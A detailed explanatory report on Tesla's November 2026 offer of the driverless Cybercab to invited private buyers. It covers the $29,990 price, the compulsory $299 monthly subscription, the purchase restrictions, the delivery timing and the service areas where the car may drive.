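# Tesla's November 2026 offer of the Cybercab to private buyers: who could buy, at what price and on what terms

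## The Cybercab, the Robotaxi service and the November 2026 offer

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car that Tesla designed to drive itself, with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla unveiled it in October 2024 (Digital Journal, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026) and has run it as a driverless taxi since September 2026, at first only in Austin, Texas. On 13 November 2026, the company began inviting selected customers to buy one for personal use for $29,990. Owners must also pay $299 a month for Tesla's Autonomy Subscription, without which the car does not drive.

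Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* describes this as the first sale to the public of a self-driving car without a steering wheel or pedals. Until now, companies such as Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have kept such cars and sold rides in them. Future control of the car matters much more to a buyer than to a taxi passenger, and most of what is unusual about the offer is how much of that control Tesla keeps. On 3 December Musk told shareholders that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month, so for now there is little to examine beyond the terms.

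### The car

Passengers in a Cybercab can choose a destination and stop the car, but the cabin description in Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026), a manual for taxi passengers dated 4 September, includes no control for steering or accelerating. A central touchscreen operates the doors, seats, climate and entertainment, starts the ride and calls for support. Switches below it move the windows. Pressing the Stop button between the ceiling lights makes the car pull over, ends the ride and connects the passenger to Tesla's support staff. In real danger, a passenger can pull the door lever all the way up, which releases the door mechanically and normally stops the car in its lane.

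In *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*, Potter mentions a hidden joystick control that has drawn scrutiny and raised doubts about how hands-off the rides are. Whatever its purpose, the joystick is not among the controls Tesla shows to passengers.

The body is 69 inches wide and a little over 55 inches high, with doors that swing outward and upward and a hood that does not open. The trunk holds 20.2 cubic feet and up to 220 pounds, which Tesla says is enough for two checked suitcases and two carry-ons. The guide also bars children under 13 "at this time". This rule is for taxi rides and may not apply to private owners. But the car also lacks LATCH anchors, the standard fittings for securing a child seat, and the same car sold to a family would lack them too.

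The mechanical details come from documents of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the US body that rates the range of electric cars. Motor1's *Tesla Cybercab Finally Reveals Key Specs* cites them for the 48-kilowatt-hour battery and 219-horsepower front motor. InsideEVs' *Full Tesla Cybercab Specs* adds that the Cybercab is the first front-wheel-drive Tesla and weighs far less than a Model 3, the company's small sedan.

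The same documents led to headlines about a range of 418 miles, but that is a laboratory result, and owners should not expect to see it. The Chinese report 新浪科技's *特斯拉Cybercab参数曝光，续航672公里、成本3万美元* (2026) gives the highway equivalent as 375 miles and cites analysts who expect an official rating of 280 to 300 miles after the EPA's usual adjustment. Tesla's target was about 300 miles.

The car's energy use supports the same conclusion. Shahan (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Is Super Efficient*, reports consumption of 165 watt-hours per mile, against 230 for the Lucid Air Pure, itself a very efficient car. Dividing the battery's 48,000 watt-hours by 165 gives a range of about 290 miles. 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉披露Cybercab更多细节* (2026) cites a projection of at least 6.1 miles per kilowatt-hour from Tesla's annual impact report. That gives almost the same range, but it is hardly independent support, because it is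 roughly the same consumption figure expressed in different units. The battery will seldom limit a private owner anyway, because the car drives only inside zones that Tesla has mapped and approved.

### Driving with nobody in charge of the road

Tesla's ordinary cars can run Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road, ready to take over if the software makes a mistake. In unsupervised driving, the software drives and no person is responsible for watching the road or taking over. The Cybercab can only drive unsupervised, because a person who noticed a mistake could do nothing to correct it except ask the car to stop.

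The technology behind the two is closely related. Tesla describes the taxi service in its own guide as built on its Full Self-Driving technology, and most of the taxis are Model Y cars, the company's small SUV, running that software. What changes is who has to deal with its failures. That makes the record of the supervised version relevant, if only indirectly. The Texas Tribune lists three US investigations into what it calls Tesla's "partial self-driving software":

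- one into crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian;
- one into dozens of incidents in which cars ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road;
- one into Tesla's failure to report crashes promptly.

These show the kind of error that a driver could step in to correct in an ordinary Tesla but that a Cybercab has no driver to correct, though they don't show how well the Cybercab itself drives.

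In news coverage, "unsupervised" usually means that no safety driver is aboard. Humans can still be involved, since Tesla's support staff can speak to passengers through the cabin's microphone and speakers, and may look through the cabin camera while doing so.

According to 凤凰网科技, Tesla's technical material lists a Level 4 autonomous mode for the Cybercab, on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. A Level 4 car does all of the driving and needs no human to step in, but only within set conditions. The most important condition for the Cybercab is location.

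This makes the subscription more important than any other that Tesla sells. An owner who stops paying for FSD on a Model Y can still drive the car by hand. If a Cybercab owner cancels, or Tesla suspends the account, the car cannot be used on public roads, as TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026) points out.

Because the Cybercab has no controls, its owner also cannot back it out if it stops in an awkward spot. A taxi company can send someone out to a stranded car, but a private owner needs software to free it. On 3 December, three weeks after the invitations went out, Musk said that Tesla had not yet finished the software an individual needs so as not to have a Cybercab "get stuck somewhere and be unable to rescue it". He expected it in "like a week or two".

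### The Robotaxi service

The offer builds on Tesla's Robotaxi service, which had been running for about seventeen months. As with Uber, a customer opens an app, enters a destination inside the displayed area, sees a fare and a waiting time, and confirms. The service began in Austin in June 2025 and expanded to Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and to Miami in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

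The Robotaxi cars in Austin at first carried safety drivers, ready to take over if something went wrong, according to the Texas Tribune, so Reuters is too generous in calling the service "unsupervised" from its first day. Autoblog's *Tesla’s $30,000 Cybercab Begins Production With No Steering Wheel* found that the Model Y taxis still needed a human "safety monitor" in most cases when the first Cybercab came off the production line in Texas. The service launched before truly driverless rides began, and only the driverless rides are evidence of whether a car without controls can work.

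The Cybercab joined the service on 3 September 2026, when Tesla gave influencers and loyal customers the first rides at an invitation-only event in Austin. Other customers could then book one through the app. On the same day Tesla put up a web form for people interested in buying fleets for commercial use, but Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* noted that the car was not for sale to the public. Tesla offered it to private buyers ten weeks later.

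Dallas followed in November. *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) reported the first rides there on 19 November and counted eight cities in Texas and Florida with driverless Tesla taxis of either model. Only Austin and Dallas had Cybercabs. Tesla also carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's rules require drivers to supervise the cars. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a report on the 3 December shareholder meeting, listed the same eight cities and a plan to bring the Cybercab to Miami by the end of that month, with Las Vegas and Arizona next.

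Counts of Cybercabs vary with the source and with what is counted. In early September, Axios found 45 registered in Texas, out of a statewide Tesla taxi fleet of 420. By mid-November, the crowdsourced site Robotaxi Tracker had 278 in operation, about 40 percent of Tesla's fleet, according to TechSpot. The latest figures are from 29 November, when *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported 1,107 on the state's register and 518 logged by riders.

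Those last two figures differ widely, and neither is an exact count of working taxis. Texas lets Tesla keep its own list of driverless vehicles, and the company added 285 cars to it on a single day, 26 November. The list may overcount because it can include cars that aren't carrying passengers, while the riders' log misses any car that nobody has reported. The working fleet probably numbered in the hundreds at the end of November and was growing quickly. It was still small compared with that of Waymo, the leading driverless-taxi company, which had more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities, The Texas Tribune reported in September. Musk's stated aim is two million Cybercabs in the United States, but Kothari suggests some skepticism about that number given Tesla's record.

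### The announcement of 13 November

Tesla announced the offer in a post on X from its Robotaxi service's account, rather than through a press release or a general sales page. Levin's *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990* quotes the central sentence: "Select customers are now being invited to purchase Cybercab for personal use." The post also gave the price and monthly fee and showed a picture of the gold car. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, wrote in a separate post that the car would drive unsupervised everywhere the Robotaxi service does. The posts are short, but they are good evidence of what Tesla wanted people to know.

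On the same account, Tesla also posted screenshots of an email to invited customers and of the order page. In the email, Tesla warned that the car works only in "supported service areas", that it needs a subscription to operate, and that "Initial availability is limited." Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, found that the order page listed a non-refundable deposit of $1,000, a first month of the subscription included in the price, and delivery in Austin. The screenshots also show Tesla's own wording, but they capture the order page on a single day, and Tesla can edit it.

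The strictest terms appear only in the purchase agreements, which the public learned about through reporters who obtained copies. *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026), published on 18 November, summarizes the initial sales agreements obtained by the news site Axios, including their limits on selling the car, lending it and earning money with it. Muller paraphrases the clauses, so the summary may miss wording that could matter in a dispute. The agreements are still the most important documents for a buyer, because they settle what a phrase like "for personal use" in a post on X includes.

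When the invitations went out, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, was still examining whether the car meets federal safety rules. None of the three kinds of document establishes whether it does.

The table gives the main terms as they stood in reports up to 4 December 2026, with the kind of document behind each.

| Term | What Tesla offers | Known from |
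|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Customers whom Tesla invites | Post on X |
| Price | $29,990 before taxes | Post on X |
| Autonomy Subscription | $299 a month, compulsory; first month included | Post on X; order page |
| Deposit | $1,000, non-refundable | Order page |
| Delivery | From December 2026, starting in Austin; no guaranteed date | Order page; press reports |
| Where the car drives | Supported service areas, which Tesla can change | Email; purchase agreements |
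| Insurance | The owner must buy it separately | Purchase agreements |
| Resale | Only with Tesla's permission; penalty of at least $50,000 | Purchase agreements |
| Lending | Generally only with the owner aboard; Tesla can allow exceptions | Purchase agreements |
| Paid rides and deliveries | Only with Tesla's authorization | Purchase agreements |

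## Who was invited, how an order works and when cars arrive

Only people who have received an email from Tesla can order a Cybercab for personal use. TechSpot noted in mid-November that Tesla had not said how it chooses whom to invite, or how many cars it will sell to them rather than keep for its own fleet.

### The invited customers

Press coverage of the invitations centers on Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology and cars on YouTube as MKBHD. Malik (2026) reports in *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet* that Brownlee announced his invitation on X soon after orders opened and posted a screenshot of a confirmed order on 14 November.

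Buyers apparently do not have to live in a city with Robotaxi service. Brownlee is based in New Jersey, which has none, yet Tesla invited him and confirmed his order. TechSpot had concluded that buyers must live in such a city, because the email warned that the car works only in supported service areas. The warning seems to be about where the car will run, not who may buy it. Brownlee recognized that he could not use the car where he lives: "It's a paperweight if I take this thing home."

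It is harder to tell whether Tesla favors people who already own its cars. *Marques Brownlee shares an update on his Tesla Cybercab order* (Renesis, 2026) describes Brownlee as a long-time Tesla owner, which would fit such a preference. But his invitation is weak evidence of how Tesla chose the others, because Tesla had a reason to invite him that applies to nobody else. In 2024 he promised to shave his head on camera if Tesla sold the Cybercab for under $30,000 before 2027, and Musk accepted the bet in February 2026.

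Tesla's comments to investors in October are a better clue to the kind of buyer it wants. Potter reports in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that the company described the first deliveries as "small". They are meant as a pilot, from which Tesla hopes to learn how to hand over and look after cars that somebody else owns. Hogan writes in *'End Of The Year'* that the customers would more or less be beta testers and that Tesla would keep the vast majority of Cybercabs.

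A company running a pilot would presumably want buyers who live near its staff and will put up with faults. This suggests Tesla favored Austin residents and loyal owners, but it is only a guess based on Tesla's likely motives. Someone who wants a Cybercab can't tell whether moving to Austin, owning another Tesla or waiting would improve their chances.

The number of invitations is unknown too. Musk's 3 December remark about selling "a few" cars referred to sales that month, and Tesla may well have invited many more people than it will supply this year. Private buyers will get a tiny share of the cars at first, since Tesla already has more than 1,000 in Texas.

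### The form for fleet buyers

Businesses have had a different route since 3 September. Alvarez (2026), in *Here's the form where you can order a Cybercab fleet from Tesla*, describes an interest form on Tesla's website that is open to the public but "quite hidden". The form asks for company details and the region where the cars would run. Applicants then choose between buying fleet vehicles, "mobility hubs and infrastructure", working with Tesla on an event, and "other". Alvarez thinks the hubs are places where Cybercabs could park, charge and get serviced.

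Nobody can order anything with this form, despite the headline. It lists no prices, delivery dates or minimum fleet size, and Tesla promises only that a representative will get in touch. The form is not just for fleets, since Tesla's support page also directs people there if they want "an individual Cybercab vehicle for commercial purposes". The two routes differ in how the buyer will use the car, because an invited customer buys under terms that rule out paid rides unless Tesla authorizes them.

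Any business can therefore apply, but only invited individuals have a definite offer, with a price and a contract. No buyer seems to have received a car through the form in its first seven weeks. On 21 October Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, told investors that all the Cybercabs coming off the Texas production line were going into the company's own taxi fleet.

At the December shareholder meeting, an investor asked whether Tesla would offer commercial insurance to help people become owners and fleet operators. Musk replied that the priority was to expand the use of Cybercabs while keeping injuries and deaths at or close to zero, according to 刘's account of reporting by the US broadcaster CNBC. He then explained why sales had been slow, but did not promise insurance.

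### What the $1,000 deposit buys

An invited customer pays Tesla a nonrefundable $1,000 to order. According to TechSpot, the payment holds a December delivery window, while Potter, reporting on the order page, writes that it "locks in a build slot".

The difference would matter if the schedule slipped. A delivery window suggests a date by which the car should arrive, whereas a build slot is only a place in the production queue. Tesla doesn't guarantee the December date, so buyers would be wise to treat the deposit as reserving a build slot.

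Even that build slot may help a buyer less than it seems to, because Tesla does not appear to be short of cars. Tesla said during a factory tour by Munro Live, a YouTube channel about car engineering, that it was already building Cybercabs faster than it was putting them into taxi service. According to Malik, the production line doesn't run every day. An invited buyer is waiting mainly for Tesla to be ready to hand cars over, which a build slot does not speed up.

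Klender, Potter and TechSpot all mention the $1,000 deposit, but none of them reports whether Tesla subtracts it from the $29,990 price. Deposits on cars normally come off the final bill, which would leave the buyer owing another $28,990 before taxes. If the $1,000 were a separate fee, the total would be $30,990, above the $30,000 limit that Musk had promised. Tesla would probably want to avoid that, so the deposit more likely counts toward the price, but a buyer should check the agreement before paying.

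The same three reports leave open what happens to the deposit if Tesla misses December. "Non-refundable" clearly covers a buyer who changes their mind, but it is less clear that it covers one who is ready to pay and gets no car. Since Tesla guarantees no delivery date, it could probably deliver in February, for example, without breaking its terms, and might then keep the deposit of a buyer who had given up waiting. The exact wording of the purchase agreements would matter, and state consumer law might too. The deposit is only about 3 percent of the price, so the risk is modest, but on the reported terms the buyer bears it.

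### December, starting in Austin

The order page lists only Austin as a place of delivery, but Malik also lists Houston, Dallas, Fort Worth and San Antonio. Both can be right if deliveries start in Austin and the other four cities follow, though Malik gives no date for them.

Austin is the obvious place to begin. Tesla builds the car near the city and has carried passengers in it there since September, so it has staff there who can help if a private owner has a problem.

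All five cities are in Texas. The Robotaxi service also covers parts of Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but according to Malik's list, an invited customer in Florida would have to take delivery in another state. The car could not drive itself home from there, because it stays inside its service areas. Brownlee has the same problem in New Jersey, and Malik could not find out where Brownlee's car would go.

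### What Musk told shareholders

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, held at its factory near Austin, Musk said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month. If Tesla has invited more than a few customers, the rest will have to wait until 2027, despite the December estimate on the order page.

When the invitations went out, Levin found it unclear when or even whether Tesla would sell to the general public. Tesla now says it intends to widen sales, and Musk expected them to grow "sometime next year", but a twelve-month window is little help to anyone deciding whether to wait or buy another car. Musk also told shareholders that the company was not yet fully ready to sell the car to the general public, according to 刘.

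One reason to sell some cars in December seems to have been Musk's bet with Brownlee. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move*, quotes Musk as saying "I do hate losing bets" and treats the remark as more or less an admission that he had rushed the first deliveries. Lellouche (2026), in *« Je déteste perdre des paris »*, also reports that Musk was speeding them up partly to win.

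The plan's small scale fits the bet, which in Malik's reading requires Musk to deliver only one Cybercab to a customer by the end of the year. But Musk had reasons to aim for December anyway. Brownlee took the deadline from a promise Musk made in 2024, and in October Tesla had told investors that it was aiming for the end of the year. A small first batch also suits a pilot. The bet adds pressure to hand over at least one car by 31 December, whether or not the software is ready. Musk did say that Tesla wanted "to just be cautious from a safety standpoint", and he may have to choose between caution and meeting the deadline.

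Brownlee has a fair objection to counting such a delivery as a win, because his bet was about a sale to "regular people like you and me" and Tesla picks these buyers itself. A few December sales would show that Tesla can deliver a Cybercab to a private owner, but not that an ordinary customer can buy one.

### Freeing a stuck car

On 3 December, Musk described the software for getting a private owner's car out of trouble as unfinished. If a Cybercab stops halfway across a garage entrance because its software can't find a way past a parked van, for example, the owner can't reverse a few feet and try again as the driver of an ordinary car would.

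Tesla's taxis have the same weakness, but the company has staff to deal with it. 刘 reports that Musk told shareholders Tesla employees connect to a stuck car remotely and drive it like a radio-controlled toy. A taxi company can also send the passenger another car while the stuck one is out of service, but a private owner may not have a second car.

Musk rejected the simplest solution, giving owners the remote control that Tesla's staff use, because he said opening it to everyone on the internet would be dangerous. He did not explain the danger, but an untrained owner could drive the car into someone while watching through its cameras, and anyone who stole the owner's login could drive it too. An owner's tool therefore has to allow enough control to free the car without allowing full control of its driving from a phone. Tesla might, for instance, limit the tool to very low speeds or require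 the owner to stand beside the car. The reports of the meeting do not describe what it has chosen.

It seems feasible for Tesla's staff to rescue private cars as well for the first few buyers, who are all close to the company's base in Austin. That would let Tesla deliver in December even if the owner's tool were late. It would become harder with thousands of private cars, because Tesla would need more staff as sales grew. Private cars may also get stuck more often than taxis in places that Tesla knows little about, such as narrow driveways and gated parking lots.

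In the meantime, owners could use the towing included in the monthly plan, according to TechSpot. But towing would be slow when a car only needs to move a few feet, which matters most if the car is blocking someone.

Musk's estimate of "a week or two" meant the software would arrive between about 10 and 17 December. If it arrived on the later date, Tesla would have two weeks to install it, check that it works for people outside the company and deliver the first cars before the year ended. That is possible for a handful of cars but leaves little room for delay, and Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) notes that Tesla's timelines have often slipped. When Musk told shareholders that the software was unfinished, Tesla had already been taking non-refundable deposits for three weeks.

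### Deliveries so far

Tesla had not delivered a Cybercab to any private buyer by 23 November, Renesis reported. Musk still described the first sales as yet to come on 3 December, as did Landymore on 7 December. Tesla is unlikely to have delivered a car in between without announcing it, because Musk has a public bet to win and good reason to publicise the first delivery.

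## What the buyer pays: the $29,990 price and the $299 monthly subscription

At $299 a month, a Cybercab owner pays $17,940 in subscription fees over five years. That is about 60% of the $29,990 purchase price and brings the combined cost to $47,930.

### What $29,990 includes

The $29,990 price includes the first month of the Autonomy Subscription but not tax. In Texas, where the first deliveries are due, the state's 6.25 percent sales tax on vehicles would add about $1,870, for a total of roughly $31,860. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk expected the car to cost "under $30,000" when he unveiled it, and the pre-tax price is $10 below that figure.

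Any other compulsory charge would therefore push the price above the target. Tesla usually adds a destination fee and an order fee to the advertised price of its cars in the United States, which together have exceeded $1,000. Press accounts of the Cybercab order page mention neither fee. Tesla may have dropped them because the first buyers collect the car near the factory, or reporters may have left them out. The final bill would show whether they apply.

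The owner also has running costs. *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Cybercab kaufen* (Schock, 2026) both list registration, insurance, parking, charging and cleaning as the owner's responsibility. Charging should be cheap. At the 165 watt-hours per mile that Shahan reported, 10,000 miles would take 1,650 kilowatt-hours, or about $260 of electricity at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. Insurance is much harder to estimate, because it isn't yet clear which insurers will cover a privately owned car with no driver.

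### What the $299 covers

Muller, who worked from the agreements, says the subscription covers autonomous driving, connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires and windshield replacements. EconoTimes adds remote support but does not mention maintenance. That is probably an omission, since TechSpot also says the plan includes maintenance.

The Cybercab's $299 monthly subscription covers unsupervised driving and the car's upkeep. That makes it broader than Tesla's existing self-driving subscriptions, although Greenbaum (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has A Very Steep Monthly Ownership Cost You Can't Avoid*, presumes that it is similar, if not identical, to them. FSD costs other Tesla owners $99 a month, and under Tesla's agreement the driver remains responsible for operating the car safely.

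The upkeep may be worth less than it sounds. Tesla states in the terms of a service package for its other cars that its vehicles need no annual maintenance or regular fluid changes. That leaves tires as the main routine expense. The package's tire plan covers damage from typical road hazards, which would include nails and potholes but not ordinary wear. Muller lists the Cybercab's tires under routine maintenance, which suggests that Tesla will replace worn ones too. An owner can check this in the agreement, and it matters because tires need replacing more often for wear than for pothole damage.

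Routine maintenance would not normally include crash repairs, or a new battery once the warranty has run out. Charging is extra too, although Tesla's *Premium Package Agreement* for its other cars includes free charging at the company's fast chargers, along with FSD, connectivity, maintenance, and tire and windshield plans.

### Musk's view that the fee is "too high"

Within hours of the announcement, Musk replied on X that the fee was too high and should match what owners of other Teslas pay for FSD and connectivity, which he put at about $115 a month, according to TMTPost's *马斯克称Cybercab每月299美元自动驾驶订阅费太高*. His figure is roughly right, since in a second article Schock puts Premium Connectivity, Tesla's data plan, at $9.99, which makes $109 with FSD.

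Tesla does not seem to have acted on the remark. EconoTimes found the order page unchanged on 15 November, and a week later Greenbaum still gave the fee as $299 a month. Musk talked about Cybercab sales at the shareholder meeting on 3 December, but Modern Robotics' summary of the main announcements includes no lower fee. A post on X does not change a contract, so anyone buying now should expect to pay $299.

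It is odd that Musk has called Tesla's own price too high but left it unchanged for weeks. He has given no date for a cut. Perhaps Tesla sees little urgency because it has so few private customers and each may be expensive to support, though this is a guess.

Matching the two fees would not guarantee $115 either, because the $99 FSD fee may rise. Tesletter's *Issue 396* reported Musk's warning that it would go up as the software improved, especially once people could nap or text during a drive. A Cybercab passenger can already do both. Tesla could therefore match the fees partly by charging other owners more.

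The $115 also leaves out upkeep. The $299 subscription is $190 a month more than the $109 that FSD and connectivity cost today. That comes to $2,280 a year, enough for roughly two sets of tires. A small two-seater won't need two sets a year, so most of the difference must be going to something else, such as unsupervised driving, support staff or profit. At $115, Tesla would have to provide the upkeep for about $6 a month or drop it from the plan, and an owner who then had to buy tires would save less than the price cut suggests.

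### The cost over one, five and ten years

The totals below combine the purchase price with the monthly fee and exclude tax, charging and insurance. The first month is counted as free, so five years of the subscription is 59 payments.

| Time owned | At $299 a month | At Musk's $115 | At $99, the FSD price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $33,279 | $31,255 | $31,079 |
| 5 years | $47,631 | $36,775 | $35,831 |
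| 10 years | $65,571 | $43,675 | $41,771 |

TechSpot and Potter give the same totals for five and ten years at $299 a month, apart from rounding. Musk's figure would save an owner $10,856 over five years, more than a third of the car's price. At $299 a month, the subscription will have cost an owner more than the car after about eight and a half years.

The ten-year total is the least reliable because it assumes that Tesla won't change the monthly fee for a decade. Each $50 increase in that fee would cost an owner another $600 a year.

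Because the fee is flat, it costs more per mile for people who drive less. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year pays about 36 cents a mile for the subscription, compared with less than 3 cents for electricity. At 5,000 miles a year, the subscription costs about 72 cents a mile. Low mileage is quite likely because the car cannot leave its service area.

### Comparison with a Model Y

TechSpot points out that the five-year cost of a Cybercab is more than the price of a new Model 3 or Model Y, but only the Cybercab figure includes five years of software and upkeep. A fairer comparison would add the cost of the same services to the Model 3 or Model Y.

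Greenbaum gives the Model Y's starting price as $39,990. Sixty months of FSD at $99 add $5,940 and the data plan adds about $600, for a five-year total of roughly $46,530. The Cybercab costs about $1,100 more, but its monthly fee includes tires and maintenance. A Model Y owner would probably spend about that much on one set of tires and a little servicing, so the two cars cost about the same. The Model 3 has usually been cheaper than the Model Y, and would probably cost somewhat less than either car.

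Whether the Cybercab or the Model Y costs less depends on how long the owner keeps the car. The Cybercab costs $10,000 less up front but about $190 more each month. Excluding upkeep, it is cheaper overall for the first four and a half years, but after ten years it has cost about $12,500 more. The Model Y's owner would have to spend $1,250 a year on upkeep to cancel out that difference, which seems like a lot for an electric car that needs no regular servicing.

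These sums include FSD for the Model Y every month, but its owner can subscribe just for a single long trip, or never. Compared with a Model Y with no subscriptions, the Cybercab becomes more expensive after just under three years, again before upkeep.

The cars also have different uses. A Model Y seats five and can be driven anywhere in the country. The Cybercab lets its passengers sleep or work on the way, which Model Y owners using FSD may not do, and it could be worth far more than a Model Y to someone who cannot drive. For most other households, a two-seater confined to parts of one metropolitan area would have to be a second car. Including the cost of the first car makes the Cybercab look much more expensive.

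Neither total accounts for resale value. A Model Y owner can sell the car to anyone, but a Cybercab owner needs Tesla's permission, which will probably lower its resale price.

### Price rises, cancellation and suspension

TechSpot reports that Tesla can raise the fee with 30 days' notice, and that owners who keep using the service after a rule change count as having agreed to it. Such terms are common in music and software subscriptions, but a customer who cancels one of those loses very little. If a Cybercab owner refuses a price increase, the $29,990 car will no longer move once the notice period ends, so the owner has a month to find other transportation.

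The owner of an ordinary Tesla who drops FSD loses only a convenience, but the Cybercab cannot drive without it, and no other company sells software for the car. Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab ownership will come with plenty of strings attached*, counts this among the restrictions that "redefine" what owning the car means.

Tesla gives no partial refunds, whether the owner cancels or the company cuts off access. An owner who cancels on the second day of a billing month loses nearly $299. Owners can avoid most of that loss by cancelling just before the next payment, but they can't choose the date if Tesla cuts them off.

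Tesla can also suspend the car's autonomous driving if the owner breaks the agreement, according to Potter. Schock says repeated safety or misuse violations, which Tesla calls "strikes", can lead to a week's suspension. His article is an AI-assisted summary of Klender's reporting, so it is weaker evidence than Muller's reading of the agreements. The ban on partial refunds suggests that the owner would not get back the subscription fee for that week, about $69, though losing the use of the car would usually be the greater loss.

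A suspension could also be a mistake, for example if a bank declines a payment or Tesla blames the owner for something a passenger did. The owner would then need a quick appeal, or a few days' grace after a failed payment. Buyers should check the agreement for both before ordering.

Tesla's agreement for FSD on ordinary cars limits what an owner can recover in a dispute to one monthly payment. If the Cybercab's terms copy that clause, an owner whose car Tesla wrongly immobilized for three months could claim only $299 under them. That limit is harder to defend for the Cybercab than for a $99 feature on an ordinary car, because the $29,990 Cybercab cannot move without the software.

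### The "subscription trap" criticism

Creative Bloq's *The Tesla Cybercab sounds like the ultimate subscription trap* compares the fee to carmakers' earlier attempts to charge monthly for parts of a car. BMW wanted $18 a month for heated seats, and Mercedes held back some of its electric cars' acceleration and sold it to owners as an upgrade. In both cases the car already had the capability, and turning it on cost the company almost nothing.

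The article rightly concedes that the Cybercab is a different case. Unsupervised driving costs Tesla money every month, because the company has to update the software and maps, pay for the data connection and keep staff on hand to help stuck cars. A single payment at purchase would have to cover those costs for the life of the car, and Tesla would have to guess how long that would be. The monthly fee also spares the buyer from paying thousands of dollars up front for software that might disappoint.

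There is a good case for including upkeep too. A driver can often feel a tire going flat or see a crack spreading across the windshield, but nobody in a Cybercab is responsible for noticing these problems. An owner who had to pay for each repair might put it off, but would have no reason to delay replacing tires that the subscription already covered. Tesla would have a reason to delay, because it would pay for each new set, but it would also have to answer for a crash in a car that its software was driving.

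Tesla could cover the same costs with a fee fixed for three or five years, or tied to inflation, instead of one it can raise at a month's notice. "Trap" is a reasonable word because the owner pays $29,990 up front and then depends on a single supplier that can change its price. If Tesla leased the car and its software together, a customer who disliked a new price could return the car at the end of the lease.

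Tesla could also protect owners by selling the driving software outright, but it has moved away from that. It once sold FSD for a single payment, which was $8,000 for some owners, according to Teslarati, and planned to end that option after 14 February 2026. At $299 a month, $8,000 would cover less than 27 months of the Cybercab subscription.

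## Where a privately owned Cybercab may drive, and under whose authority

The first private owners will probably be able to use their cars only in Austin, because Tesla plans to deliver the first Cybercabs there and the car cannot drive itself out of the zone where it starts. Officially, owners can use the car in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla decides which areas to include, but the car must also be legal under state and federal rules, and the federal regulator is still examining whether it is.

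### How a supported service area works

The whole route of a trip, including its start and end, must stay inside a supported service area, the mapped zone where Tesla lets the car drive. When Tesla enlarged its Austin zone at the end of August, Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab fleet grows in Austin ahead of launch event* (2026) noted that taxi passengers could start or finish a ride in the new neighborhoods only if the entire route stayed inside the zone.

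A trip between two addresses inside the zone can therefore still require a detour if the quickest road crosses an area that Tesla has left out. The taxi app accepts only destinations within the displayed area, and an owner's car will presumably work the same way. To reach a destination outside the area, the owner could ride to a point near the edge, leave the Cybercab parked there and continue by other means.

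The Austin zone covered about 288 square miles after the August expansion. A square of that size would be 17 miles on each side and 24 miles from corner to corner. The zone has an irregular shape, but few trips inside it are likely to be much longer than 24 miles.

Some roads inside the zone may also be closed to the car. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, cites a passenger who said a ride to the Domain, a shopping and office district in north Austin, took 70 minutes instead of 10 because the Cybercab could not use highways. This is one person's experience from September, less than two weeks after the car entered service, and Tesla may since have opened some highways to it. Such detours could be a bigger problem for an owner who relies on the car every day than for a taxi passenger, who can call an Uber next time.

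### Tesla's right to redraw the map

Tesla can change the boundaries after the sale, and so far it has mostly expanded them. According to Teslarati, the Austin zone grew in steps from about 20 square miles in mid-2025 to 264, then stayed the same for roughly ten months before the latest increase of 9 percent.

The reported terms don't prevent Tesla from shrinking a zone. It might do so after a serious crash on a particular road, or if a regulator objected to how the cars handled an area. If the new boundary excluded the owner's street, a Cybercab parked at home could not leave, and one still inside the zone could not drive home.

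The map for private cars may also differ from the taxi map. EconoTimes reports that the contract restricts owners to areas that Tesla enables for Robotaxi operations but allows a separate map for personal use. No other outlet mentions this clause, and EconoTimes is a minor one, so buyers may want to check the agreement for it. Tesla could plausibly want a separate map because a private car has to reach its owner's driveway or parking space, while a taxi can stop at the curb on a main street.

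### Why the lists of cities differ

Press reports differ on where private owners can use the car, largely because some describe where Tesla will deliver it and others where Tesla's taxis run. Klender describes the offer as open to "a select few in the Austin area", which fits the first deliveries. Malik names five Texas cities where Tesla will deliver the car. Potter adds Miami, Orlando and Tampa because that list covers the cities where the taxis run. The lists are consistent once delivery and use are separated.

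The best evidence on where a privately owned Cybercab may drive is a post by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, the car will work unsupervised "in all the same geo locations as the robotaxi". Anderson (2026), in *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To Private Buyers, With Prices Starting At $29,990*, reaches the same conclusion from the order page. The robotaxi operates in eight cities.

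| City | Delivery to private buyers | Cybercab taxis | Driverless Robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | From December 2026 | Since September | Yes |
| Dallas | Listed, no date | Since November | Yes |
| Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio | Listed, no date | None; Model Y only | Yes |
| Miami, Orlando, Tampa | Not listed | None; Model Y only | Yes |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Not listed | None; Model Y only | No; drivers supervise |

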